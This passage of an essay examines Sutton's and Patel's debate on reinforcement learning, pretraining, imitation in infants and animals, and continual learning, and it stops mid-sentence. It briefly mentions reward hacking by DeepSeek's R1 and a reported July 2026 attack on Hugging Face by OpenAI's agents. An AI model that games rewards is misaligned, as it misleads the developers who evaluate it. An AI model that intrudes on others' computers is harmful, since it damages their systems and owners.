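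DeepSeek attributes those numbers to having done little reinforcement learning on repairs to large programs, because each repair took so long to test. It expected to improve the results by running tests in parallel with the training. So although the small gain seems to support Sutton, it reflects how slow feedback was in early 2025 more than what this kind of training can achieve.

Attempts take much longer in a laboratory. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts. If a program can check each one in a second, one machine needs about two months to check them all, and a thousand machines need about an hour and a half. If each attempt is an experiment that takes a day, one laboratory would need more than 14,000 years, and a thousand laboratories would still need more than 14 years. An agent that learns from laboratory work has to learn much more from each experiment than R1-Zero learned from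 each attempt, whether or not it began with a language model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits poorly with a strict version of Sutton's distinction. OpenAI's agents could not have deduced from axioms how another company's computers would respond. They had to act and take account of the results, and they did so well enough to cause serious damage. The incident shows that these agents can act effectively in a part of the world whose rules nobody gave them. But trial and error is easier there than in chemistry, because computers respond within seconds and an intruder can usually try again, while a chemist who spoils a sample has to make another.

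DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people at any task that has a reliable checker, and thinks the difficult tasks are those without one. To train R1 to be helpful in general conversation, where no such checker exists, DeepSeek trained a second network on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which response in a pair would be judged better. It used rewards from networks of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because with more steps R1 was liable to find answers that scored well without being good, a failure called reward hacking.

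This distinction differs from Sutton's division between mathematics and the empirical world. A chemical reaction is empirical, yet its outcome is an excellent check on a prediction about it, while a program can't mark a mathematical proof in ordinary language by comparing one number with another. Patel's hope of extending the olympiad method therefore looks most plausible for tasks with clear, quick answers, and least plausible where the answer is slow to arrive or a matter of opinion.

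Yue and colleagues recommend something close to Sutton's programme. In the training they studied, a model gives one answer, which is graded once. They suggest letting it act repeatedly in a real environment and revise its approach after each response, and they cite Sutton's work with David Silver as describing this kind of training. They would still start from a pretrained network, possibly one already trained to imitate a stronger model.

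### Whether gradient descent makes a network generalise

Patel also took the olympiad as evidence of generalisation, meaning that what a system learns in one situation helps it in others. He said that earlier systems could barely do basic arithmetic, while the new ones could handle a whole class of very hard problems. Sutton replied that nothing in gradient descent favours a solution that generalises well. He said that when a network does generalise well, "the researchers did it", by trying one design after another until something worked.

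A very small model can show how far this is right. Suppose a gardener always applies one gram each of two fertilisers together, and the plants grow two centimetres taller. The model has one weight for the effect of each fertiliser, and training reduces the error

$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the observation perfectly, among them (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

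$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 2(w_1 + w_2 - 2)$$

The two slopes are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount at each step. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, they move to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and eventually settle at (1, 1), the perfect solution nearest to the starting point.

Gradient descent thus favours some solutions over others, although the error formula doesn't include any such preference. Researchers call this implicit bias. Sutton is right that the favoured solution need not be the one that generalises, but he is wrong if he means that the method treats all solutions alike. If only the first fertiliser works, the correct solution is (2, 0), and the model will wrongly predict a centimetre of growth from the second one alone. More observations of both fertilisers together would never correct this. A gardener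 who tried one without the other would find the error at once, which is a small argument for learning by acting.

The preference also depends on people's choices. If the gardener records the second fertiliser in tenths of a gram, the same amount becomes 10 instead of 1, and the model has to satisfy $w_1 + 10w_2 = 2$. Starting from zero, gradient descent now reaches a solution in which the second fertiliser accounts for about 1.98 centimetres of growth and the first for only 0.02, although the plants have not changed. This illustrates Sutton's remark that the researchers are responsible, because the way they represent the data decides which solution counts as nearest.

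The starting point matters just as much. From (3, 0), the original model settles at (2.5, −0.5), because gradient descent lowers both weights equally until the sum is 2. Pretraining gives a language model a starting point of this kind, and reinforcement learning then looks for a solution nearby. Nguyen and colleagues tested how nearby it stays. If training moves the weights only slightly, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, the network's output is approximately

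$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

which is a linear model like the gardener's, with billions of weights instead of two. They found that this approximation often described reward-trained language models well, and that the models' internal features had changed very little.

Nguyen and colleagues review earlier research on networks in this condition, which found that they quickly learn the patterns they already respond to most strongly when training starts. They generalise well when a task depends on those patterns but may need far more data when it doesn't. To generalise well on other tasks, a network has to change its internal features, which can take long training. Pretraining can therefore help or hinder generalisation, depending on how much the new task resembles the old text.

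In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gains from training stopped generalising after the fifth pass through the problems. The model's success rate on the training problems kept rising, from about 69% to 77%, but its score on new problems stayed at around 72%. Gradient descent was fitting the model to the training problems throughout, and until the fifth pass this also improved its score on new ones.

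Sutton also objected to Patel's example on the grounds that if a problem has only one solution, finding it isn't generalisation. That may explain why a model comes to solve its training problems, but it doesn't explain success on a new examination, where the model has had no chance to adjust its weights to the questions. Patel also mentioned programming, where many designs meet the same specification and, he said, models increasingly choose ones that developers like. Sutton replied that people keep adjusting the systems until they generalise. This may well be true, but a system that generalises because engineers tuned it still generalises, so his claim is about who deserves the credit.

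His more troublesome objection is that nobody knows what was already in the models' pretraining data. DeepSeek tried to remove test questions from its pretraining text, but admits that variations may have remained. It also found that some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its network may have learned from another company's AI by accident. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5 networks, which Yue and colleagues and many others used in their experiments, could reason well even without the usual prompt format. They suspect that something in the pretraining data explains this.

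DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek also repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight mathematics network released in August 2024, before solutions from the first reasoning models could have spread across the web. After this training, the network scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that had been through ordinary fine-tuning. These tests make it unlikely that the models were reproducing memorized answers, but they can't rule out that a model had been trained on hundreds of solutions that used the same trick. Many human contestants also prepare by studying such solutions.

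## Infants, seal hunters and squirrels

Patel suggested, expecting Sutton to agree, that children first imitate the people around them and later learn from experience, much as a language model goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Sutton answered "No, of course not", then claimed that supervised learning does not happen in nature. If he is right, developers who begin with imitation are using a method that no known intelligence started with.

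### What Sutton and Patel claimed

Sutton told Patel that in their first six months, infants wave their hands and move their eyes around without anyone giving them examples of the movements to make. An infant may want to produce the sound its mother makes, but it has no target for the actions that produce it. He did not count school as evidence against his view, because it comes much later and he thinks nobody should base a theory on an exception. Squirrels, he said, learn all about the world without school. He also said psychologists recognise basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation, apart perhaps from some "extreme cases" in humans.

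Patel replied by citing the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. An Arctic hunter has to find a seal, kill it and make the meat safe to eat. Patel argued that no one could reason through so many steps alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, so knowledge accumulates over generations.

Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) shows how much Inuit seal hunters need to know. They look for a seal's breathing hole, smell it to check that a seal still uses it, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. They then cover the hole with snow and leave a piece of down that moves when the seal comes up. Henrich contrasts them with John Franklin's British expedition, whose 105 surviving men abandoned their ships near King William Island in 1848. All of them died in a region where Inuit families lived. The men had ordinary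 human brains and their lives depended on learning, although illness and the size of the group also made survival harder.

Sutton said he saw seal hunting the same way as Patel, but he still called culture "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error learning and prediction, and language a "small veneer". He thought that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that no animal has gone to the moon or made semiconductors, and that AI researchers want to reproduce whatever enabled people to do so.

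Sutton's "small" must describe the mechanism that lets people learn from one another rather than its effects, since he told the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2026 that learning from others is "extremely important" and that culture and language give people big advantages. His argument depends on the mechanism being a modest addition to an animal that already predicts and experiments. Alfred Lin, one of the podcast's hosts, remarked that the human brain has hardly evolved in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that it is fundamentally the same machine. People 10,000 years ago already had the mechanism, so this doesn't show whether it is small, but it does suggest that modern people owe most of their advantage over those earlier people to inherited knowledge.

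### Saying "Paris"

Sutton gave a clearer example on the same podcast, in which a teacher tells a pupil that the capital of France is Paris. The pupil hears the answer but isn't told how to move the muscles to say it. Sutton says even this lesson is not literally supervised learning, because muscle movements are the body's output. Javed added that the teacher's movements would be the wrong ones to copy anyway, because if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound.

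Researchers who study imitation call this the correspondence problem. As *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* explains, a learner has to turn what it sees or hears into a matching sequence of its own movements. Let $y^*$ be the sound that the pupil heard, $a$ the pupil's muscle commands, and $f(a)$ the sound that those commands produce in the pupil's own mouth. The pupil has to find commands that make the difference

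$$d\big(f(a),\, y^*\big)$$

small. The teacher supplies $y^*$ but can't supply $a$, so the pupil has to experiment and listen.

Sutton is right that nobody supplies the muscle commands, but the pupil is still copying the word. Learners can copy a goal, a result or a series of steps and work out the movements for themselves. Sutton blurred the distinction between copying these things and copying movements in the interview, when he went from the lack of targets for an infant's movements to the claim that psychologists recognise "nothing like imitation".

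Only the claim about copying has much bearing on language models. A language model outputs tokens rather than muscle movements, and the word "Paris" on a web page is exactly what it would have to output, so it has no correspondence problem to solve. Animals never receive examples of their own outputs because of how their bodies work, which doesn't show that such examples are a bad start for a system that can have them. But if animals and children learned nothing by copying one another, there would be more reason to doubt that copying could contribute much to intelligence.

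A child who tries to say "Paris" hears its own attempt, whereas pretraining never exposes a network to the effects of its own actions. In an appendix to *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy describes what he considers a closer equivalent of human learning. Developers would give the model a mathematics problem and a person's worked solution, let it write its own answer, and reward it if the answer was correct. The model would then use the demonstration as information but learn from the result of its own attempt.

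### Whether newborns imitate

Patel suggested that babies try to move their mouths the way they see their mothers move theirs. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore had reported something similar in 1977. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which the infants were 12 to 17 days old. An adult showed each infant a neutral face for 90 seconds, then stuck out the tongue, opened the mouth or pushed out the lips, repeating the same gesture four times in 15 seconds. The infant had 20 seconds to respond. Six graduate students who did not know which gesture the infant had seen then watched videos of the infants and ranked the three gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one.

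Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the infants were imitating. A baby that young has probably never seen its own face, so it would have to solve the correspondence problem with almost no practice. Many psychologists came to believe that people are born with a special capacity for imitation.

In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) tested whether 106 infants imitated gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They showed them 11 different models, two of them non-social, and found that infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture. They could reproduce the apparent imitation of earlier studies, but it vanished when they added more controls. These controls matter because a baby that sticks out its tongue at anything interesting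 will seem to imitate an adult who does the same, unless researchers also show it other interesting things. Sticking out the tongue is the main source of doubt because it was the gesture newborns matched most consistently in an analysis of many studies cited in *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*.

Meltzoff and colleagues obtained the raw data, listed 11 flaws in the design and found significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls their analysis statistically liberal and reports that how much a newborn seemed to imitate did not predict its later social behaviour. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* defends the effect on other grounds, arguing that most studies with negative results tested babies after their first week,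 while the vast majority of tests around birth succeeded. But the infants in Meltzoff and Moore's experiment were also more than a week old.

The evidence for imitation in newborns is therefore weak for everything except sticking out the tongue, and disputed even for that. This favours Sutton on the first months of life. However, according to the British Psychological Society, Oostenbroek and her colleagues think imitation probably emerges from around six months, the end of the period Sutton asked about. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concludes from their results that humans learn to imitate rather than being born able to. That would fit Sutton's view that imitation rests on more basic kinds of learning. Even so, children who start imitating in their first year could use imitation for most of their later learning, including learning to talk.

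### Children who copy useless steps

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared young chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children in 2005. An adult pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then used the stick in a lower opening to get a reward. The box was sometimes opaque and sometimes transparent, and anyone looking into the transparent box could see that the first step had no effect on the reward. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps with the opaque box but left out the useless one when they could see inside. The children usually copied the useless step with either box.

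The children may have thought the adult wanted them to do it, or that it was part of a game. Either way, they copied a series of actions, including one that earned no reward from the box. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that there is nothing like imitation in how people learn.

Their behaviour looks foolish with a puzzle box but makes sense for skills like the ones Henrich describes. One of his examples is preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, which people in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and leave for days before eating. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a cook who skipped the other steps might notice nothing wrong for years. Trial and error works badly when the harm appears so late and could have many other causes, but a cook who copies every step avoids the harm without knowing which steps matter.

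### What songbirds and squirrels learn from others

Songbirds get examples of desired behaviour, although Sutton also told Patel that animals do not. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, usually his father's, and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that white-crowned sparrows never developed a normal song if he deafened them after they heard adult song but before they began to sing. The birds needed to hear their own attempts as well as remember the song.

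Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues found a possible learning signal in zebra finches in 2016. They played a distorting sound over certain syllables while the birds sang and recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The neurons' activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose when an expected distortion did not come, much like the difference $\delta$ in temporal-difference learning. Songbirds thus seem to imitate through reinforcement learning, using an adult's song as the standard and finding the muscle commands that meet it by trial and error.

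Squirrels also learn from one another, although not always by copying. In *Grey squirrels (Sciurus carolinensis) show a feature-negative effect specific to social learning* (2009), Hopewell, Leaver and colleagues let six squirrels watch another squirrel take a nut from one of two covered pots. They then hid a new nut and let the watcher choose a pot. For three of the squirrels, the new nut was always in the pot that the demonstrator had not chosen. Over 100 trials, these squirrels chose correctly 59, 62 and 63 times, and they improved towards the end. For the other three, the nut was in the pot that the demonstrator had just emptied, and they chose correctly only 47 to 49 times, no better than chance.

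Hopewell and colleagues explain this by noting that grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time, so when one squirrel digs up a nut, the others can expect the hole to be empty. The researchers tested another six squirrels with a coloured card marking a pot in place of a demonstrator, and these squirrels found the two rules about equally difficult. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Sutton's account of animal learning quite well. The squirrels that watched another squirrel used its behaviour as evidence about where food was, but they failed when they had to copy the demonstrator.

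Other experiments tested something closer to learning a skill. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study in which young American red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts more efficiently after seeing an adult do it. In *Behavioural type drives discovery and exploitation of a novel foraging task*, Wild, Uyehara and colleagues (2026) gave wild California ground squirrels boxes that released food when a squirrel turned a lever. Of 58 squirrels, 27 learned to use them, and those with more chances to see others succeed learned faster. The researchers counted a chance whenever a squirrel was at the same box within ten seconds of another's success, so part of the effect could come from spending more time at the box.

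In Godfrey, Cameron and Hickling's *Social learning in a nocturnal marsupial* (2023), only two of eight possums solved a food puzzle on their first night with it. Another 15 possums watched them from neighbouring pens for five nights, then all solved it on their own first night. In *Persistence and conspecific observations improve problem-solving abilities of coyotes*, four of the five coyotes that had watched a demonstrator opened a puzzle box on the first day, compared with one of five that had not. These animals may have learned only that the box contained food and could be opened, but even that would save them a lot of trial and error.

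Someone who fully understood a squirrel would therefore understand some learning from others. But the animals in these experiments did nothing like the faithful copying of long procedures that seal hunting depends on. When Sutton says "almost all the way", he assumes that this last step is easy once the rest is in place, and the animal studies can't show that. Squirrels haven't evolved this ability in millions of years, although perhaps they had little use for it.

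### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

Karpathy begins *Animals vs Ghosts* by agreeing with much of what Sutton says about nature. Animals watch demonstrations, but other animals don't move their limbs for them. The closest thing to supervised learning he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to bring a spoon to the child's mouth, and he doubts that the child's brain trains directly on the movement. He traces Sutton's ideal to Alan Turing's proposal for a "child machine" that would learn by interacting with the world. No one has an algorithm that can learn everything from experience in the world, and Karpathy asks whether one exists.

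People usually offer AlphaZero and animals as proof that such an algorithm is possible. Karpathy rejects the AlphaZero example because he thinks Go is essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe, far simpler and more closed than the real world. He rejects the animal example because animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this so soon if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner would.

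Evolution must have prepared the zebra's brain before birth. Karpathy believes that much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, and that the rest is closer to fine-tuning something powerful that already exists. A neural network with billions of weights also needs a good starting point. Developers can't re-run evolution, but they have a vast number of internet documents. He therefore calls pretraining on them "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get to a point where reinforcement learning can begin to work.

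He sees the resulting systems as "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, rather than as animals. Further training could make them more like animals. They could also stay permanently different from animals, as aeroplanes are from birds, and still change the world. He admits considerable uncertainty, and thinks AI laboratories may be focusing too much on improving their current methods. He lists curiosity, fun, self-play among many agents, and culture among the ideas they could still take from animals.

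Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, traces the difference to what shaped each kind of mind. Animals evolved where failing at almost any task could mean death, which favoured general abilities. Language models learn mostly by imitating text, and are then trained for rewards on particular tasks and selected for what keeps users coming back. He expects people who think of the models as animals to predict their behaviour badly.

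On 17 October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected to Karpathy that DNA can't contain the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution seems to provide an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. The arithmetic supports Patel's point about DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so there is about one bit for every 17,000 connections. But a short rule can generate a large pattern, and the zebra shows that evolution can pass on at least some practical knowledge in compressed form.

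Karpathy accepted that DNA must encode learning algorithms. He answered that pretraining gives a network both facts and general abilities, such as learning from examples in its current input. He thinks the facts may hold a network back by making it rely on them too much. He would like researchers to find ways to remove some of this knowledge while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems.

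Karpathy also described an early failure of his own, an agent he worked on at OpenAI that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It received too few rewards, as the Minecraft agent did without human videos, and he now thinks the project came far too early. Developers have since built such agents on top of language models, which supply the understanding of text and web pages that his agent lacked.

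Karpathy's boldest claim in the conversation was that people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for tasks like problem-solving. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, saying he predicts other people and himself better when he assumes they use it for those tasks too. Neither cited an experiment, and Karpathy's case for pretraining doesn't depend on the claim.

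### How far this answers Sutton

Karpathy's zebra example shows that animals are poor evidence for learning everything from scratch within a single lifetime. A researcher who discovered exactly how a squirrel learns would still need a substitute for what it was born with. Sutton also allows for learners that start with prior knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital that future robots could begin as copies of robots that had already learned. The remaining dispute is whether human text is a good source of that initial knowledge.

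Sutton has a strong reply here, although he didn't make it in either interview. Evolution is a form of trial and error. Zebras that inherited bad ways of moving died, so survival tested what the rest passed on. Pretraining tests a network only against what somebody wrote. "Crappy evolution" describes pretraining's role in preparing a learner, but the two processes work very differently, and Sutton's complaint that pretraining lacks ground truth still applies.

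Henrich's work partly answers that complaint. Culture has also undergone selection, because people who prepared manioc badly fell ill and hunters with poor methods went hungry. Written instructions based on successful practice reflect some of this testing, even though a network trained on them never faced it. But much of the text on the internet has not been tested this way, and pretraining also rewards a network for predicting rumours and bad advice.

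Sutton's appeal to nature is a weaker argument against language models than he made it sound to Patel. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that animals are a source of inspiration for AI but not a constraint on it. If so, the absence of supervised learning in animals shows that intelligence can arise without it, but not that a machine can't start with it. Karpathy makes the same point with his comparison to aeroplanes.

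Karpathy's wish to remove knowledge from language models brings him closer to Sutton than his defence of pretraining suggests. If researchers could keep a model's ability to learn and discard most of its facts, pretraining would be much more like evolution as Patel describes it. Karpathy described this as research still to be done and did not say how to separate the ability from the facts.

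## The new employee and learning on the job

Even if researchers could strip a language model down to the "cognitive core" that Karpathy describes, it would still have to learn the particulars of its work. Patel raised this in the interview with the example of new employees, who he thinks become useful by learning what each client prefers and how the company works. Sutton agreed, and neither thinks deployed language models learn this way. Patel found it odd that AI systems can solve mathematics problems that almost no animal could, yet can't do something all mammals can. Sutton recognised this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find hard are easy for computers, and vice versa.

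Patel and Sutton drew different conclusions from the example of the new employee. Patel suspects that developers can add learning on the job to a language model, perhaps quite simply. Sutton thinks such learning needs better algorithms than developers use now.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton explains the need to learn on the job with the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in a short 2024 paper. He also used the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data. If the world is far more complex than any agent in it, an agent's knowledge can only be approximate. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called these approximations severe. An agent does best to fit its approximation to the part of the world it is in, and nobody can do this beforehand without knowing where the agent will end up.

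According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect the big world hypothesis to hold even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, partly because more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. Javed also argued on a podcast that the two largest systems in the world would be equally complex, so neither could contain a full model of the other. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes a similar idea as a problem in which an agent faces limits whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment it has to learn about.

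*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that improving models converge on the same representation of the reality behind their data. If so, an agent trained in a wide enough range of simulations might need no further learning in the real world. For the new employee, though, the two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. A system could understand physics and the general habits of accountants perfectly and still not know that one particular client wants the bad news first, because that preference doesn't follow from any general law.

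The big world hypothesis is therefore a good argument that a useful agent must take in new information at work. It doesn't establish that the information has to go into the weights, and it isn't an argument against pretraining. Javed said on the podcast, "We can do as much pre-training as we want," but he objects that the learning then stops.

### Why developers can't simply keep training

Huang pointed out that she could already update a model's weights from its conversations with users. Javed agreed, but said that doing this one example at a time would cause catastrophic forgetting of what the model had already learned. Sutton told Patel that such forgetting was a clear case of bad generalisation.

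Forgetting can happen in a model with only two weights. The gardener in the olympiad section always used two fertilisers together and saw two centimetres of growth, so the model settled on one centimetre for each. Suppose the gardener now tries the first fertiliser alone and the plants don't grow. Training on this result lowers the first weight from 1 to 0 but leaves the second at 1, because the second fertiliser wasn't used. The model now predicts one centimetre from both together, although the gardener has seen two centimetres every time. It forgets because nothing in the new data corrects its predictions about the old. Weights of 0 and 2 would fit all the observations, and gradient descent would find them if it trained on the old and new results together.

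Many of a language model's weights help produce different kinds of text, so training on a single new example can disturb a lot of unrelated answers.

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. It can happen even when the network doesn't need to remember its old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) that developers with a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

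### The Nature experiments

Dohare and colleagues took 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired them to make about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task in turn, the same network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks stay equally hard on average, so a falling score means the network is losing its ability to learn.

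The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn its own features. Some did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%; guessing would score 50%. Dohare and colleagues saw the same pattern with many network designs and settings. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the decline worse.

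In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object from a different collection, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot called an ant learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor every two million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent that changes its own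 behaviour also changes the data it learns from, so it may need to keep adapting even if its environment stays the same.

Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to anything. Others had become near copies of each other. A network's random starting weights give it a wide variety of features to build on, and Dohare and colleagues think ordinary training uses up this variety.

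### Continual backpropagation

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. Backpropagation is the usual way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. The new algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Update all the weights on the latest example by ordinary gradient descent.
2. Update a running score of each unit's usefulness. A unit with output $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$ gets the score
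$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$
so a unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if later units take little notice of it.
3. Set aside any unit that is still new, to give it time to become useful.
4. Add a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a running count. Once the count passes 1, pick the unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the count.
5. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

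Because its outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those weights. They also give it the lowest possible score, so it needs protection from replacement at first. Replacement is slow. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the fraction of units replaced at each update was one in 100,000, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

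With this change, the network kept learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the 18-layer network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps, although the researchers also had to add a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone had worked well on the ImageNet tasks, so replacing units is not the only way to preserve plasticity.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) repeated several of these tests with more mixed results. Continual backpropagation preserved plasticity except in the experiment with a growing number of objects, where Dohare and colleagues had reported complete success. The penalty on large weights failed on the ImageNet tasks. The remedies appear to depend on details of the set-up, but in both papers networks lost plasticity under ordinary training.

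### Plasticity in language models

All of those networks were small by the standards of language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the problem in language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

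Practice with other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese at first. In the end, every model started to learn it more slowly. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, whereas a model with 83 million weights held out until after the seventh. The effect was fairly small, and the researchers had to choose carefully when to test so that differences between the languages didn't hide it. They estimate that the decline begins after

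$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. They conclude that scale alone can't prevent it.

Their formula also predicts a later onset for larger models, at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, 9 trillion for 7 billion weights, and 81 trillion for 100 billion weights. The last figure is more than five times as much text as DeepSeek used for pretraining, but it is only a rough guide because a model that size would be over 300 times larger than any in the experiment. If it is even approximately right, a large model could learn on the job for a very long time before this problem mattered much. Forgetting would be a more urgent obstacle, since it can follow from a single update.

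Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not try it. Some of their measurements suggest it may not be enough. In a model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, much as in the *Nature* experiments. But in a model with 12 million weights, learning kept getting worse even after the share of dormant units stopped growing in the fifth cycle. Replacing dormant units can't be the whole answer if a model can lose plasticity without more units becoming dormant. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) extends this work to models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and finds deterioration in the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into predictions.

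### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He would steadily add new units and give every weight its own step size, or learning rate, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. Most weights would have tiny step sizes and keep what they stored, while a few would move quickly to take in a new example. The network would have to learn the step sizes as well as the weights.

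Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, show why the right step size depends on what the learner is tracking. Suppose a learner tries to follow a quantity that drifts by a typical amount $\sigma$ between observations, and each observation has a typical error of 1. The best step size is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2}}{2}$$

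If $\sigma$ is 0.1, this is about 0.10, so the learner should move a tenth of the way towards each new observation. If $\sigma$ is 1, it should move 62% of the way. Similarly, an employee gives little weight to one odd request from a client whose tastes never change, and a lot of weight to the latest request from a client who keeps changing their mind.

The researchers tested IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992. It increases a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction, and reduces it when the corrections cancel out. In one test, 15 of the learner's 20 inputs were irrelevant, and the correct weights for the other five occasionally flipped between 1 and −1. IDBD learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs and track the changes in the other five weights. It did as well as a learner whose step sizes the researchers had chosen with full knowledge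 of the problem. The standard methods RMSProp and Adam could not distinguish between the two groups of inputs.

Degris and colleagues used linear models, which are much simpler than language models, and they list problems that must be solved before IDBD can be used in deep networks. IDBD is very sensitive to the scale of the problem. When they made the correct weights ten times larger or smaller, the best setting for its main parameter shifted by five orders of magnitude.

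The *Nature* experiments did not test a cure for forgetting either, so the claim that it is curable is a prediction. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on the old kinds as it learned new ones, because the researchers wanted to measure plasticity alone. Sutton thinks that combining the two methods well would produce a far better kind of continual learning, and he hopes to do it in the next couple of years.

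Separate step sizes can't raise the second fertiliser's weight to 2 in the gardener's model, because the new result contains no information about that fertiliser. A small step size for the first weight would protect the old prediction, but only by preventing the model from learning the new one. A large network has more weights that the old answers hardly use, where it can store new knowledge, and fresh units would add more. Where old and new knowledge depend on the same weights, the network also needs some reminder of the old knowledge.

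Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to a finished language model, because the algorithms have to learn how to learn while the network is acquiring its knowledge. He would therefore train a new foundation model from the start. Human text could still be useful for this, but the networks already trained on it would not be. Patel's argument, by contrast, depends on keeping the pretrained network.

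### How much a reward can teach

Patel asked Sutton whether reinforcement learning could take in information as quickly as a new employee needs to. He later explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model learning from the final outcome gets on the order of one bit of information per episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

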